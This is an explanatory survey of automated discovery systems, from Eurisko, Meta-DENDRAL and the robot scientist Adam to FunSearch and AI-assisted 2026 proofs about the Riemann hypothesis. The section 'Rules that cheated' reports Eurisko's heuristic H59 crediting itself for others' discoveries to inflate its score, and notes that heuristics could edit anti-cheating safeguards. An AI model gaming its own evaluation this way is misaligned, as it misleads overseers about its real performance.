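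Another design came from a bug. Eurisko had a test that examined a region's neighbours on a grid after checking that they were inside the grid. Eurisko generalised the test by dropping those checks, so the test treated a region at the left-hand edge as the neighbour of one at the right-hand edge. This produced a remarkably small memory cell that cannot work on a flat chip. Lenat points out that it would work on a Möbius strip, a strip whose ends are joined after a half-twist.

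### Rules that cheated

Eurisko raised a heuristic's Worth when the heuristic helped produce something valuable. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, reached a Worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited until he worked out that H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture.

This was hard to prevent, because heuristics could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against cheating. The measure of success was safe only once Lenat put a small part of the code out of their reach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of current self-improving programs, counts Eurisko as a forerunner and finds that current programs still need robust internal ways of evaluating their own changes.

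Another new heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the program had written. Eurisko happened to delete that one early, which solved the problem.

Eurisko failed most clearly when it changed its own control loop. Lenat had stored the loop as units so that the program could improve it, but every such change introduced bugs. He blamed Eurisko's poor understanding of programming. Storing the loop this way still let Eurisko explain what it was doing and notice when it might be stuck in an infinite loop.

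### Did new slots change the representation?

Eurisko could add to its vocabulary. During the work on chips, a slot called Parts came to hold dozens, sometimes hundreds, of entries per device. One heuristic was to split any slot that became three times as full as average, so Eurisko divided Parts into Gates, DopedRegions and other slots. It could then store and use heuristics that applied only to gates.

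A new slot could also let Eurisko express a long rule as a short statement. Eurisko found that when it defined one concept using another, as it had defined primes using divisors, the good conjectures about the new concept usually involved the old one. It recorded this by adding one word to the unit for the slot DefinedUsing. That word has the same effect as a rule to look for conjectures that connect a new concept with whatever defined it. Lenat says AM lacked this common sense when it compared unique factorisation with Goldbach's conjecture. That is odd, because his thesis describes a rule that already made AM prefer conjectures about multiplying primes.

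Lenat ran one experiment on whether the slots Eurisko invented matter. He gave the program deliberately exaggerated data about Americans' incomes and spending. It conjectured that the middle class spends all its income, using a slot it had invented to record how a concept's related concepts are connected to each other. When Lenat removed the heuristic that had created the slot, Eurisko never found the conjecture.

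Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, propose a test under which this might count as a real extension. They require a new term to do two things for a family of problems:

- It must pay for itself. The length of its definition, plus the total length of the solutions that use it, must be less than the total length of the solutions without it.
- It must bring some problem within reach that the program could not solve before with the same amount of searching.

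Suppose a new slot takes ten lines to define and shortens each of twenty rules by two lines. It removes forty lines and adds ten, so it meets the first requirement. Lenat's experiment is some evidence for the second requirement, since the conjecture appeared only with the new slot. But that requirement concerns a family of problems, and the evidence is one conjecture from caricatured data. Lenat does not report what happened to other conjectures.

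There is also a strong argument that the representation never changed. Lenat explains that Eurisko can make a slot by combining a relation with two existing slots. With 100 slots and 10 relations, this gives 100,000 possible combinations, and the program can use the results to make more. The space is therefore infinite, but Lenat supplied everything needed to construct it. Eurisko split Parts according to differences in format that the entries already had. The invented slot about related concepts made Eurisko look for the conjecture about the middle class, but the program's vocabulary of classes, income and spending could already express that conjecture.

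The second argument seems stronger. The new slots improved the search as AM's numbers did, by making useful combinations short and easy to find. People made the larger changes, such as breaking up the blocks of code and describing chips by their current paths. Lenat put the invention of slots between AM's new concepts and a truly open search through all representations, which he thought might someday be possible.

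### Forty years without a check

For a long time nearly everything known about Eurisko came from Lenat. *EURISKO/AM review*, a summary that the researcher Rob Allen posted in 1984, relies entirely on papers by Lenat and a colleague, and asks for corrections. The main exception is the tournament. Lenat's opponents saw the fleets, and he cites a 1981 magazine report that listed the winning design in full. This makes the win easy to believe, but doesn't show how much the program contributed. In 2025 the gaming blog post *Note to Self* was still trying to establish the basic facts, and expressed concern that the story was turning into folklore.

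Lenat later told people who asked for AM and Eurisko that he had kept no copy. In 2023, White_Flame found AM's code in an archive that also contained Eurisko's, which looked complete and was mixed with files for the Traveller game. The programmer seveno4 has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the software Lenat used. Its instructions explain how to load the program, start it and set how much it prints, but not what it discovers.

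There seems to be no published analysis of these runs. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) could serve as a model for one. It reconstructs and runs the original code of the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that proved theorems in logic. A similar study of Eurisko could repeat the H13 experiment, whose results Lenat published in enough detail to check. If the recovered files include the whole game, it could also run the fleet search without anyone removing heuristics each morning and compare the result with random changes alone. A modern computer should need far less than 1,300 hours.

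### Verdict

Eurisko reaches the second step with its fleets and its chip device, which were new designs in a vocabulary that Lenat and his colleagues had supplied. The fleets are the stronger evidence because other people tried to beat them. However, Lenat shares the credit for them.

Eurisko also reaches the third step. It defined its own slots and used them in later work, and unlike AM's prime numbers, these slots were not concepts that mathematicians already had. But they were useful mainly within Eurisko, and the evidence that they were useful at all comes from Lenat.

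Eurisko does not reach the fourth step, even though it could edit more of itself than AM or BACON could. Lenat recognized one reason when he wrote that a program experimenting on a simulation of Newtonian physics might rediscover Newton's laws, perhaps in another form, but could never discover Einstein's. Eurisko was limited in the same way in the fleet contest, where it had only the rulebook to work from.

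## What was new in the findings of Meta-DENDRAL and the robot scientist Adam?

Unlike Eurisko, Meta-DENDRAL and Adam worked with measurements of real molecules and yeast, so they could find facts about nature that nobody knew. Both did, and scientific journals published the results. It is harder to judge how much of each discovery was already contained in the form of answer that the builders had chosen.

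### Working backwards from fragments

Meta-DENDRAL grew out of DENDRAL, which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began at Stanford in 1965. Lederberg was involved in NASA's plans to look for life on Mars, and he wanted a way to identify compounds that were not in any library on Earth. The instrument for this was a mass spectrometer, which breaks a substance's molecules into pieces by bombarding them with electrons, then sorts the charged pieces by mass. A chemist then has to work out which molecule would break into those pieces.

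For example, three carbon atoms, nine hydrogens and one nitrogen can form four different molecules if each atom makes its usual number of bonds.

| Compound | Structure | Mass of its most common fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Propylamine | CH₃–CH₂–CH₂–NH₂ | 30 |
| Isopropylamine | (CH₃)₂CH–NH₂ | 44 |
| Ethylmethylamine | CH₃–CH₂–NH–CH₃ | 44 |
| Trimethylamine | (CH₃)₃N | 58 |

If the strongest signal is at 30, the compound is probably propylamine. If it is at 44, two candidates remain and the chemist needs more data. DENDRAL worked the same way on larger molecules. Lederberg's algorithm could list every possible structure without repeats, and the chemist's constraints removed most of them. The program then ranked the rest by how well their predicted fragments matched the spectrum.

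To predict fragments, the program needed rules about which bonds break. One rule covers the first three compounds in the table: the bond that breaks joins the carbon next to the nitrogen to another carbon. DENDRAL's builders got such rules from experts. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recall in *DENDRAL* that one of them worked almost daily with a chemist to turn his knowledge into code. For example, one rule for estrogens is that the bonds between carbons 14 and 15 and between carbons 13 and 17 break, and a hydrogen atom moves.

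### How Meta-DENDRAL learned its rules

DENDRAL used a theory of how molecules break, and Meta-DENDRAL was meant to produce one. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, in *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, present it as their first step towards a program that forms scientific theories. Its input was a set of molecules whose structures chemists already knew, along with their spectra. It then worked in three stages:

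1. For each signal in each spectrum, it listed the breaks that could have produced a fragment of that mass.
2. It searched for rules that covered many of these breaks. It began with the most general rule, that any bond may break, and added details about the atoms near the bond, such as which elements they are and how many neighbours or hydrogens they have. It kept a more detailed rule if the rule still explained signals in many of the molecules but predicted fewer breaks in each.
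3. It checked the surviving rules for fragments that they predicted and the spectra did not show, then merged or removed rules that overlapped.

For the amines in the table, such a search could narrow "any bond" to "a bond between two carbons" and then to "a bond between two carbons, one of which is next to a nitrogen".

The first stage needs some limit on what can break, because almost any mass can be explained if enough bonds break at once. The builders therefore supplied a set of constraints they called the half-order theory. Lindsay and colleagues list the main ones. At most three bonds may break in one step, and none of them may be a double or triple bond or part of an aromatic ring. Two bonds on the same carbon may not break together, and at most two hydrogen atoms may move between the pieces.

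The team first checked that Meta-DENDRAL could recover rules chemists already knew. They then gave it three related families of steroids, the ketoandrostanes, for which nobody had published rules. These molecules share a skeleton of four joined rings and have one, two or three ketone groups, in which an oxygen atom is double-bonded to a carbon. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* published the program's rules for all three families in 1976.

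These rules are more than a list of facts, because they also predict how other members of each family will break. But they predict only where a molecule breaks. Chemists can also explain that the bond near the nitrogen breaks so easily because the nitrogen shares electrons with the charged carbon beside it, which stabilises the fragment. Meta-DENDRAL could not express this kind of explanation. Lindsay and colleagues describe the single notation for hypotheses, a diagram of atoms joined by bonds, as an important limit on where DENDRAL's methods apply.

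DENDRAL's programmers, by contrast, could add concepts. In the McLafferty rearrangement, which chemists had described years earlier, a hydrogen atom moves to another part of the molecule before a bond breaks. The programmers gave this sequence a name in the program so that rules for particular compounds could refer to it. Meta-DENDRAL produced a flat list of rules, with no named process for later rules to use.

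Few chemists took up the DENDRAL programs, even after Stanford licensed them to a software company, and Lindsay and colleagues call their effect on organic chemistry "quite limited". One reason was that the programs were most useful when they left between about a dozen and a hundred candidates. With fewer, a chemist could probably have solved the problem alone, and with a thousand or more it was hardly solved at all. The programs' limited use doesn't make the steroid rules any less new.

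### A robot that tests its own guesses

Adam could also collect its own data. Ross King and his colleagues built it at Aberystwyth University in Wales, in a space about the size of a small van, with a freezer full of yeast strains, incubators, three robot arms and devices for handling liquids. They gave it the problem of *orphan enzymes*. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, and genes contain the instructions for making them. An orphan enzyme is one that biologists have good reason to think works in yeast, though they don't know which gene it comes from.

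Adam's background knowledge was a model of yeast metabolism, written in the logic programming language Prolog. It covered about 1,200 genes and 800 *metabolites*, the chemicals that a cell's reactions use and make. Adam could use the model to deduce which metabolites a cell could still make without a given gene.

Adam proposed genes by *abduction*, which means inferring something that would explain an observation if it were true. In the usual logical form, which King gives, a theory and a hypothesis together must imply the observation. Here the theory is the model of metabolism, the observation is that yeast carries out a certain reaction, and the hypothesis is that a particular gene encodes the enzyme for that reaction.

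Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so 13 orphan enzymes allow about 78,000 possible gene-enzyme pairs, which is far too many candidates. Adam narrowed them down with a standard heuristic from biology, that genes with similar sequences often do similar jobs. It looked up genes that encode the same enzymes in other species and searched the yeast genome for similar ones, which left 20 hypotheses.

### One enzyme from start to finish

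The best-documented case is the enzyme 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which fungi need to make lysine, one of the building blocks of proteins. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s, and some saw it as a possible target for fungicides, but they did not know which genes encode it.

Adam's search produced three candidate genes, YGL202W, YJL060W and YER152C. If one of them encodes the enzyme, a strain without that gene should have trouble with that step in making lysine. Adding a metabolite connected with the step should therefore affect that strain's growth differently from a normal strain's.

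For each candidate, Adam took from its freezer a strain without the gene and grew it in a rich liquid. It then moved a measured quantity of cells into a plainer liquid with selected metabolites added. It did the same with the normal strain. Yeast makes the liquid cloudier as it multiplies, and Adam measured the cloudiness at least every half hour for up to five days. It took 6,657,024 measurements in the whole study, which form 26,495 growth curves of about 250 points each.

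Adam's software then tested whether it could tell the two strains apart by how they responded to a metabolite. It repeated the test with the labels on the curves shuffled to estimate how often it would do as well by chance.

| Gene | Role already on record | Accuracy in telling the strains apart | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| YGL202W | Processing aromatic amino acids | 80% | Below 0.0001 |
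| YJL060W | Processing kynurenine, a related compound | 73% | 0.0084 |
| YER152C | None | 74% | 0.0332 |

These differences are modest, perhaps because the remaining genes can make up for a missing one. If three genes encode the enzyme, removing one leaves two working. Yong (2009), in *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist*, reports that 14 of the 20 candidate genes have close duplicates elsewhere in the yeast genome. King thinks this duplication is why the genes went undiscovered for so long.

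Growth is only indirect evidence, since a missing gene can affect it in many ways. The team therefore purified the protein from each gene and tested it directly by mixing it with 2-aminoadipate and a second chemical the enzyme needs. A working enzyme makes glutamate from these. A further reaction uses up the glutamate and makes a substance that absorbs ultraviolet light, so the absorption rises. All three proteins catalysed the first reaction in the test tube, and the growth curves suggest that they matter in a living cell.

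### How many of the twenty were new?

The team reported that Adam had confirmed 12 hypotheses for which there was no earlier evidence. Their table of results shows how they got this number:

- 18 of the 20 hypotheses passed the growth test at the usual 5 per cent threshold.
- Five of those 18 already had strong support in published work. Adam treated the enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete.
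- One of the 18, for the gene BCY1, was probably a mistake. BCY1 has another known function that could explain the change in growth.

That leaves 12. The five already known links are a useful check, because Adam found them without being given the answers. A sixth known link, for the gene MEU1, failed Adam's growth test, so the test can miss true links.

Manual enzyme tests directly confirmed two of the 12 new links. They covered only the three genes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase, and one of these, YGL202W, was among the five that biologists already had evidence for. The other ten new links rest on growth curves, though for eight of the 12 the probability of the result arising by chance was 0.0005 or less.

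According to Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*, four members of Adam's own team, not an outside laboratory, did the manual experiments to confirm its findings. They used a different method from the robot's, which makes the experiments a better check than running Adam again. The same material includes a separate study for each of the 20 genes, so other biologists can see exactly what Adam did.

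Adam's builders were restrained in describing its findings. A statement from the University of Cambridge (2009) calls them "simple but new", and Yong quotes King as saying that they are "modest" but "not trivial". King's team also raised Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. On this view, Adam's discoveries were already implicit in how the team had set up the problem. Yong partly agrees, since he thinks the answers were effectively hidden in the data Adam started with.

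That objection seems too strong. Sequence data suggested the candidates but could not show which were right. Two of the 20 failed the growth test and a third was probably wrong. Prime numbers were implicit in AM's starting concepts because they follow from definitions, but Adam had to run an experiment to find out whether YER152C helps yeast make lysine. The objection is much stronger against the *form* of the answer, since every hypothesis Adam could propose in this study was that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme.

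### What Adam could not do

Adam could run for a few days without help, though its builders advised having a technician nearby. In this study it could not extend any of these:

- **Its hypotheses.** Adam could pair genes with enzymes. It had no way to propose that yeast uses a reaction missing from the model, or that one gene controls when another is active.
- **Its experiments.** Adam could choose a strain and a growth liquid, with up to four added metabolites from a choice of six. That allows 57 different liquids for each strain.
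- **Its measurements.** Adam could measure only how cloudy the liquid became. When growth turned out to be too indirect, it was the people on the team who decided to purify proteins and test them.

People had set up Adam's work beforehand. The University of Cambridge statement says that Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build the model of metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. People also worked out why biologists had missed the genes. Their explanation combined duplicated genes, enzymes that handle more than one reaction, and misleading existing records. It was more general than any of Adam's 20 hypotheses and could not be stated in the language Adam used.

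The team also reused the growth curves Adam had recorded to compare how fast different strains grow, with a surprising result. A few deletion strains grew much more slowly than the normal strain, but most grew slightly faster, which casts doubt on a common assumption that evolution has tuned yeast for the fastest possible growth. The researchers came up with this comparison, since none of Adam's hypotheses were about whether yeast grows as fast as it can.

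### Choosing experiments and inventing them

Choosing between experiments is something machines do well, and King's group had shown this with an early version of the robot scientist in 2004. It worked on yeast genes whose functions biologists already knew, so its findings were rediscoveries. The aim was to see how cheaply it could reach them. King gives the ideal rule as

*V*(*H*) = min over *e* of [*c*(*e*) + Σ *P*(*o* | *e*, *H*) *V*(*H* after *o*)]

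Here *H* is the set of hypotheses still possible, *c*(*e*) is the cost of experiment *e*, and the sum runs over the experiment's possible outcomes *o*. *V*(*H*) is the expected cost of distinguishing between the hypotheses in *H*, and it is zero when there are none left to distinguish.

Suppose exactly one of four equally likely hypotheses is true. Experiments that always split the remaining hypotheses in half find it in two rounds. Testing one hypothesis at a time takes 2.25 rounds on average: one round a quarter of the time, two rounds a quarter of the time, and three otherwise. Splitting is better if both kinds of experiment cost the same, but if a splitting experiment costs three times as much, splitting costs 6 units in total, against an average of 2.25 for testing one at a time. Finding the best sequence for many hypotheses takes too much computing, so real systems approximate it. King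 reports that the 2004 system competed well with human choices and was much more efficient than choosing at random or always choosing the cheapest experiment.

In this rule, *e* ranges over experiments that somebody has already listed. King's August 2026 survey treats inventing an experiment as a separate, little-studied problem. To invent one, a machine would have to derive an observable difference between rival hypotheses, find an intervention and a measurement that could reveal it, and turn these into a sequence of physical steps using the available equipment. Adam's choice of which metabolite to add was selection, whereas deciding to purify the proteins would have been invention.

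King concludes that every existing system can perform only limited classes of experiment, and that people have already specified its possible actions and measurements. He includes systems that use language models to plan chemical experiments, which he says generally recombine procedures from their documentation or training data. Inventing instruments such as the microscope and DNA sequencing, which opened up whole fields, is beyond these systems. King built Adam and Eve and believes that progress towards Nobel-quality AI discoveries is ahead of schedule, so he has good reason to present the field favourably. This gives some weight to his admission that machines do not yet invent experiments.

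### Eve and the newer laboratories

King's next robot, Eve, looks for drugs. It tests compounds on a biological target, learns which chemical structures tend to work, and uses that to choose what to test next. In 2015 the team reported that Eve had found that TNP-470, a compound others had studied as a cancer treatment, blocks an enzyme in one of the parasites that cause malaria. The finding was new and potentially useful, but Eve's hypotheses were even simpler than Adam's, since each was only that a certain compound would do well in a certain test. The team had chosen the targets and set up the tests.

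King reports that Eve was also used to test claims from other people's breast cancer research. The tests found significant evidence that 43 of the claims were repeatable, and that 22 still held after changes such as a different team or different cells. Adam's ten untested links would be good candidates for similar tests.

King traces today's *self-driving laboratories* back to Eve. In these laboratories, software uses each round of results to choose the next experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and made a photocatalyst (a material that uses light to drive a reaction) six times as effective. It also describes A-Lab, which made inorganic compounds that computers had proposed, though other chemists have disputed that any of them was new. Reviews of such laboratories find them useful but limited to a stated objective,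 purpose-built equipment and a narrow search space. The laboratories also struggle with tasks such as handling solids and maintenance.

Genesis, a newer robot scientist in King's field of yeast biology, returns to Adam's style of work at a much larger scale. According to *Genesis* (2024), its designers want it to run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, at a hundredth of the cost of a human scientist in an ordinary laboratory, though parts of the machine were still incomplete in 2024. Its model has thousands of interacting components and tens of thousands of parameters. Adam measured only growth, but Genesis will measure the chemicals inside the cells and which genes are active. People chose these measurements too, but they allow tests of many more kinds of hypothesis. Genesis could therefore find much more than Adam without being any better at changing its own language.

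### New words for a theory

King's survey describes the invention of new concepts as a central problem that AM and Eurisko raised and nobody has solved. In logic, the problem is called *predicate invention*. A predicate is a property or relation that a theory can mention.

A program that has only the relations "father" and "mother" needs four rules to define "grandparent": the father of a father, the father of a mother, the mother of a father and the mother of a mother. If it invents the relation "parent", two rules define that and one more defines "grandparent". Defining "great-grandparent" would take eight rules in the old vocabulary but just one more in the new one. The invented relation makes the theory shorter and the next definition much easier to find, though it doesn't make anything expressible that wasn't before.

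Programs that learn logical rules can invent new concepts in small cases. King says that these concepts have often been hard to interpret and that searching for them takes a lot of computing. He thinks language models will help by suggesting meaningful names and definitions, which a logic program can then check. But that check shows only that a concept is consistent with what the program already assumes. King argues that a new concept becomes scientifically useful only when it also compresses observations, supports correct predictions, helps explain something and survives experiments.

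Adam could test hypotheses by running experiments on yeast, but nothing in it proposed new concepts. AM and Eurisko constantly produced new concepts but could test them only against mathematics and simulations.

### Verdict

Meta-DENDRAL and Adam both reach the second step, more clearly than any program described so far. Meta-DENDRAL found rules for the ketoandrostanes, for which chemists had published none, and at least two of Adam's links between genes and enzymes were new and have direct chemical evidence. Six of Adam's 20 hypotheses were rediscoveries, in that biologists already had the evidence, although Adam's growth test supported only five of the six. Eve also reaches the second step.

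Meta-DENDRAL could add details to a description of a bond, and Adam could fill a gap in its model, but neither defined a concept of its own and then used it in later work. Although BACON found nothing new to science, it went further in this respect when it assigned masses to blocks.

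## Have later mathematics programs produced concepts that mathematicians use?

HR, a program from the late 1990s, mainly defined concepts, which Adam never did. Simon Colton developed it at the University of Edinburgh with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, and its initials stand for the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. In *Refactorable Numbers*, Colton (1999) describes it as a program that invents and analyses definitions in number theory, graph theory and finite algebra.

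HR stores each concept as a table of examples. It begins with a few tables, such as the whole numbers paired with their divisors, and a small set of rules that make new tables from old ones. One rule counts rows, which turns the table of divisors into a table of how many divisors each number has. Another joins two tables. By joining these two, HR can pick out the refactorable numbers, whose count of divisors is itself one of their divisors. For example, 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors and 6 divides 12, but 10 is not, because it has four divisors and 4 does not divide 10. MathWorld's *Refactorable Number* lists the first few as 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36, 40, 56 and 60.

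HR also looks for patterns in its tables. It found that a refactorable number always leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8. Its developers later proved this, and they found for themselves that every odd refactorable number is a square, which explains most of the pattern. An odd number has only odd divisors, so if its count of divisors is one of them, that count is odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Odd squares always leave a remainder of 1. An even number that is not a multiple of 4 is refactorable only if its half, which is odd, is also refactorable, so it leaves a remainder of 2. Multiples of 4 can only leave 0 or 4.

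Colton presented the refactorable numbers as a machine's invention, but MathWorld traces them to Kennedy and Cooper, who wrote about them in 1990 as "tau numbers". AM's numbers with many divisors had also turned out to be known already. The refactorable numbers still got some use. In 2002 Zelinsky proved Colton's conjecture that no three consecutive integers are all refactorable. Colton, Bundy and Walsh report in *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences* that the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences accepted seventeen of HR's sequences, each with conjectures HR had found. An entry there means that an editor found the sequence interesting, which is weaker evidence than mathematicians using it.

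### A pattern in the knots

People devised the most useful concept in this section after using a neural network to work out where to look. Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with the topologists András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, and published the result in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021).

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Topologists describe knots by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends. Some come from the geometry of the space around the knot, such as its volume. Another, the signature, is a whole number defined algebraically, and nobody knew of a close connection between the two kinds. The team trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants, and it was right for about 78 per cent of the knots, far more than chance would explain. They then measured how much the prediction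 changed when each input changed slightly. Three inputs affected the prediction much more than the rest, and all three described the shape of the region close to the knot.

Juhász and Lackenby combined the three into one quantity, which they named the *natural slope*, and conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature, with an error that grows at most in proportion to the volume. They then constructed counterexamples and proved a corrected version with an extra geometric term. The same group has since written a longer paper about the natural slope.

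The network identified which variables were worth comparing, a job BACON's users had always done themselves. But it chose from a list the topologists had drawn up, and it produced no formula. Experts were needed to define the slope, recognize that the conjecture was false and repair it.

### Evolving programs against a score

FunSearch, another DeepMind system, looks for mathematical objects by evolving the programs that construct them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. People write the outline of a program and a way to score its output. Given two of the better versions, a language model writes a third. The system runs and scores it, and adds good versions to a pool that later prompts draw from. FunSearch keeps several separate pools so that one early success does not crowd out other approaches.

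FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*. Take all lists of *n* digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection that contains no line, and the question is how large it can be. For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 lists. The largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496, and FunSearch found one with 512. It evolved only a short function that ranks the lists. The fixed part of the program added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line.

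The function is code, so people could read it. In a related construction, the researchers noticed a symmetry that the program exploited and used it to narrow the next search and improve another bound. This is the closest FunSearch came to producing a concept, and again people had to notice it.

AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves whole programs instead of one function. It raised the record for the kissing problem in eleven dimensions, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, from 592 to 593. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in a trial on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, thought an expert in the right area might have got any one of the results by working on it long enough.

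Both systems need a score, so someone must first decide what counts as a better answer. Cap sets can be scored by size, but there is no such score for how good a definition is.

### Three results about the primes

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Its zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) were thought to lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, the *critical line*, apart from a family that mathematicians understand completely. This is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859. AI systems produced three important results about it in 2026, and number theorists have studied the first two closely enough to describe them.

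In August, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, used Claude to prove that more than two-thirds of these zeros lie on the line. The previous record was a little over five-twelfths. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Anthropic claimed more modestly that Claude can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas in surprising ways.

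Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, supports the modest version. Ye identifies two key ingredients in the August proof, an "inertia mechanism" and a way to use Hugh Montgomery's work on the spacing of zeros without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Ye then proves the two-thirds result again from two older papers, one by Bombieri and one by Murty and Zaharescu, and asks whether somebody could have combined them 26 years earlier. If so, the machine's contribution was what Boden calls combinational creativity, and a strong example of it, since specialists had overlooked the combination for a generation.

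Other people did start working on the result. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026), which also contributes to the question, cites a second proof by Lamzouri from September and a paper by Knausgård from October that raises the proportion above 67.35 per cent. With Ye's, that makes four papers in about three months, the quickest uptake of any machine result described here, although all four address only the problem that the machine had just solved.

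The second result came in October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers at once. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) counted 372 open problems solved, under a tenth of those the system had tried. One of the papers proved the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis under which the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Mathematicians had long expected any proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this one introduced none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

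### The Riemann hypothesis itself

On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and of its generalisation to Dirichlet *L*-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... The proof consisted only of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes 175,187 files totalling about 17 million lines, all of which passed several independent checks. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

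The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Suppose there are *N* solutions. Stepanov constructs a polynomial of degree *D* that vanishes *M* times at every solution, just as (*x* − 1)³ vanishes three times at 1. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, so *MN* is at most *D*, and *N* is at most *D*/*M*. A larger *M* for the same *D* therefore gives a better bound.

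Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate repeated vanishing with a chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift is a standard construction that turns a highly symmetric function on one group into one on a different group. When the sum over primes runs up to *x*, the chain has about √*x* links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Number theorists have used theta lifts for decades, but Alpöge expected the length of this chain to astonish them.

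If any 2026 proof contains a new method, it is probably the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, locates all the difficulty in one estimate, which combines the chains with known tools from several parts of number theory. The other two steps, which derive the hypothesis from that estimate, are well understood.

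People can so far explain those two steps better than the estimate. When Maier wrote, three days after the release, nobody could explain the whole argument, including Alpöge. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide is only 265 pages, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it leaves to the Lean code. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. All of this work aims to understand the one theorem, and nobody seems to have used a long chain of theta lifts on a different kind of problem yet.

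According to *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge steered the work towards the analogy with Stepanov, but says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Permanents and matrix multiplication

The *determinant* of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* − *bc*, and its *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n* × *n* matrix, both are sums of the same *n*! products, except that half of the determinant's terms carry a minus sign. The minus signs allow cancellations that let a computer find the determinant in a number of steps that grows like a power of *n*. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent if the only operations are addition and multiplication. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic analogue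 of P ≠ NP.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives Anthropic's lower bound for computing the permanent, which is about 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3) operations, up to a constant in the exponent. This grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, because *n*ᵏ is 2 to the power *k* log *n*, and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log *n*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either bound.

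The proof combines tools that specialists already knew. It uses a variant of Volker Strassen's *asymptotic spectrum* to split the problem into two cases, then settles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other by *diagonalisation*. Georg Cantor used diagonalisation in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits, since one can always write a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, the second in its second, and so on. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book" and sees a similar structure in both companies' proofs, with a difficult compression step before the diagonalisation.

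Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni developed a research programme called Geometric Complexity Theory, which applies algebraic geometry and the theory of symmetry to this question, because they thought the old tools were inadequate. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, so the new framework turned out to be unnecessary, at least for this problem.

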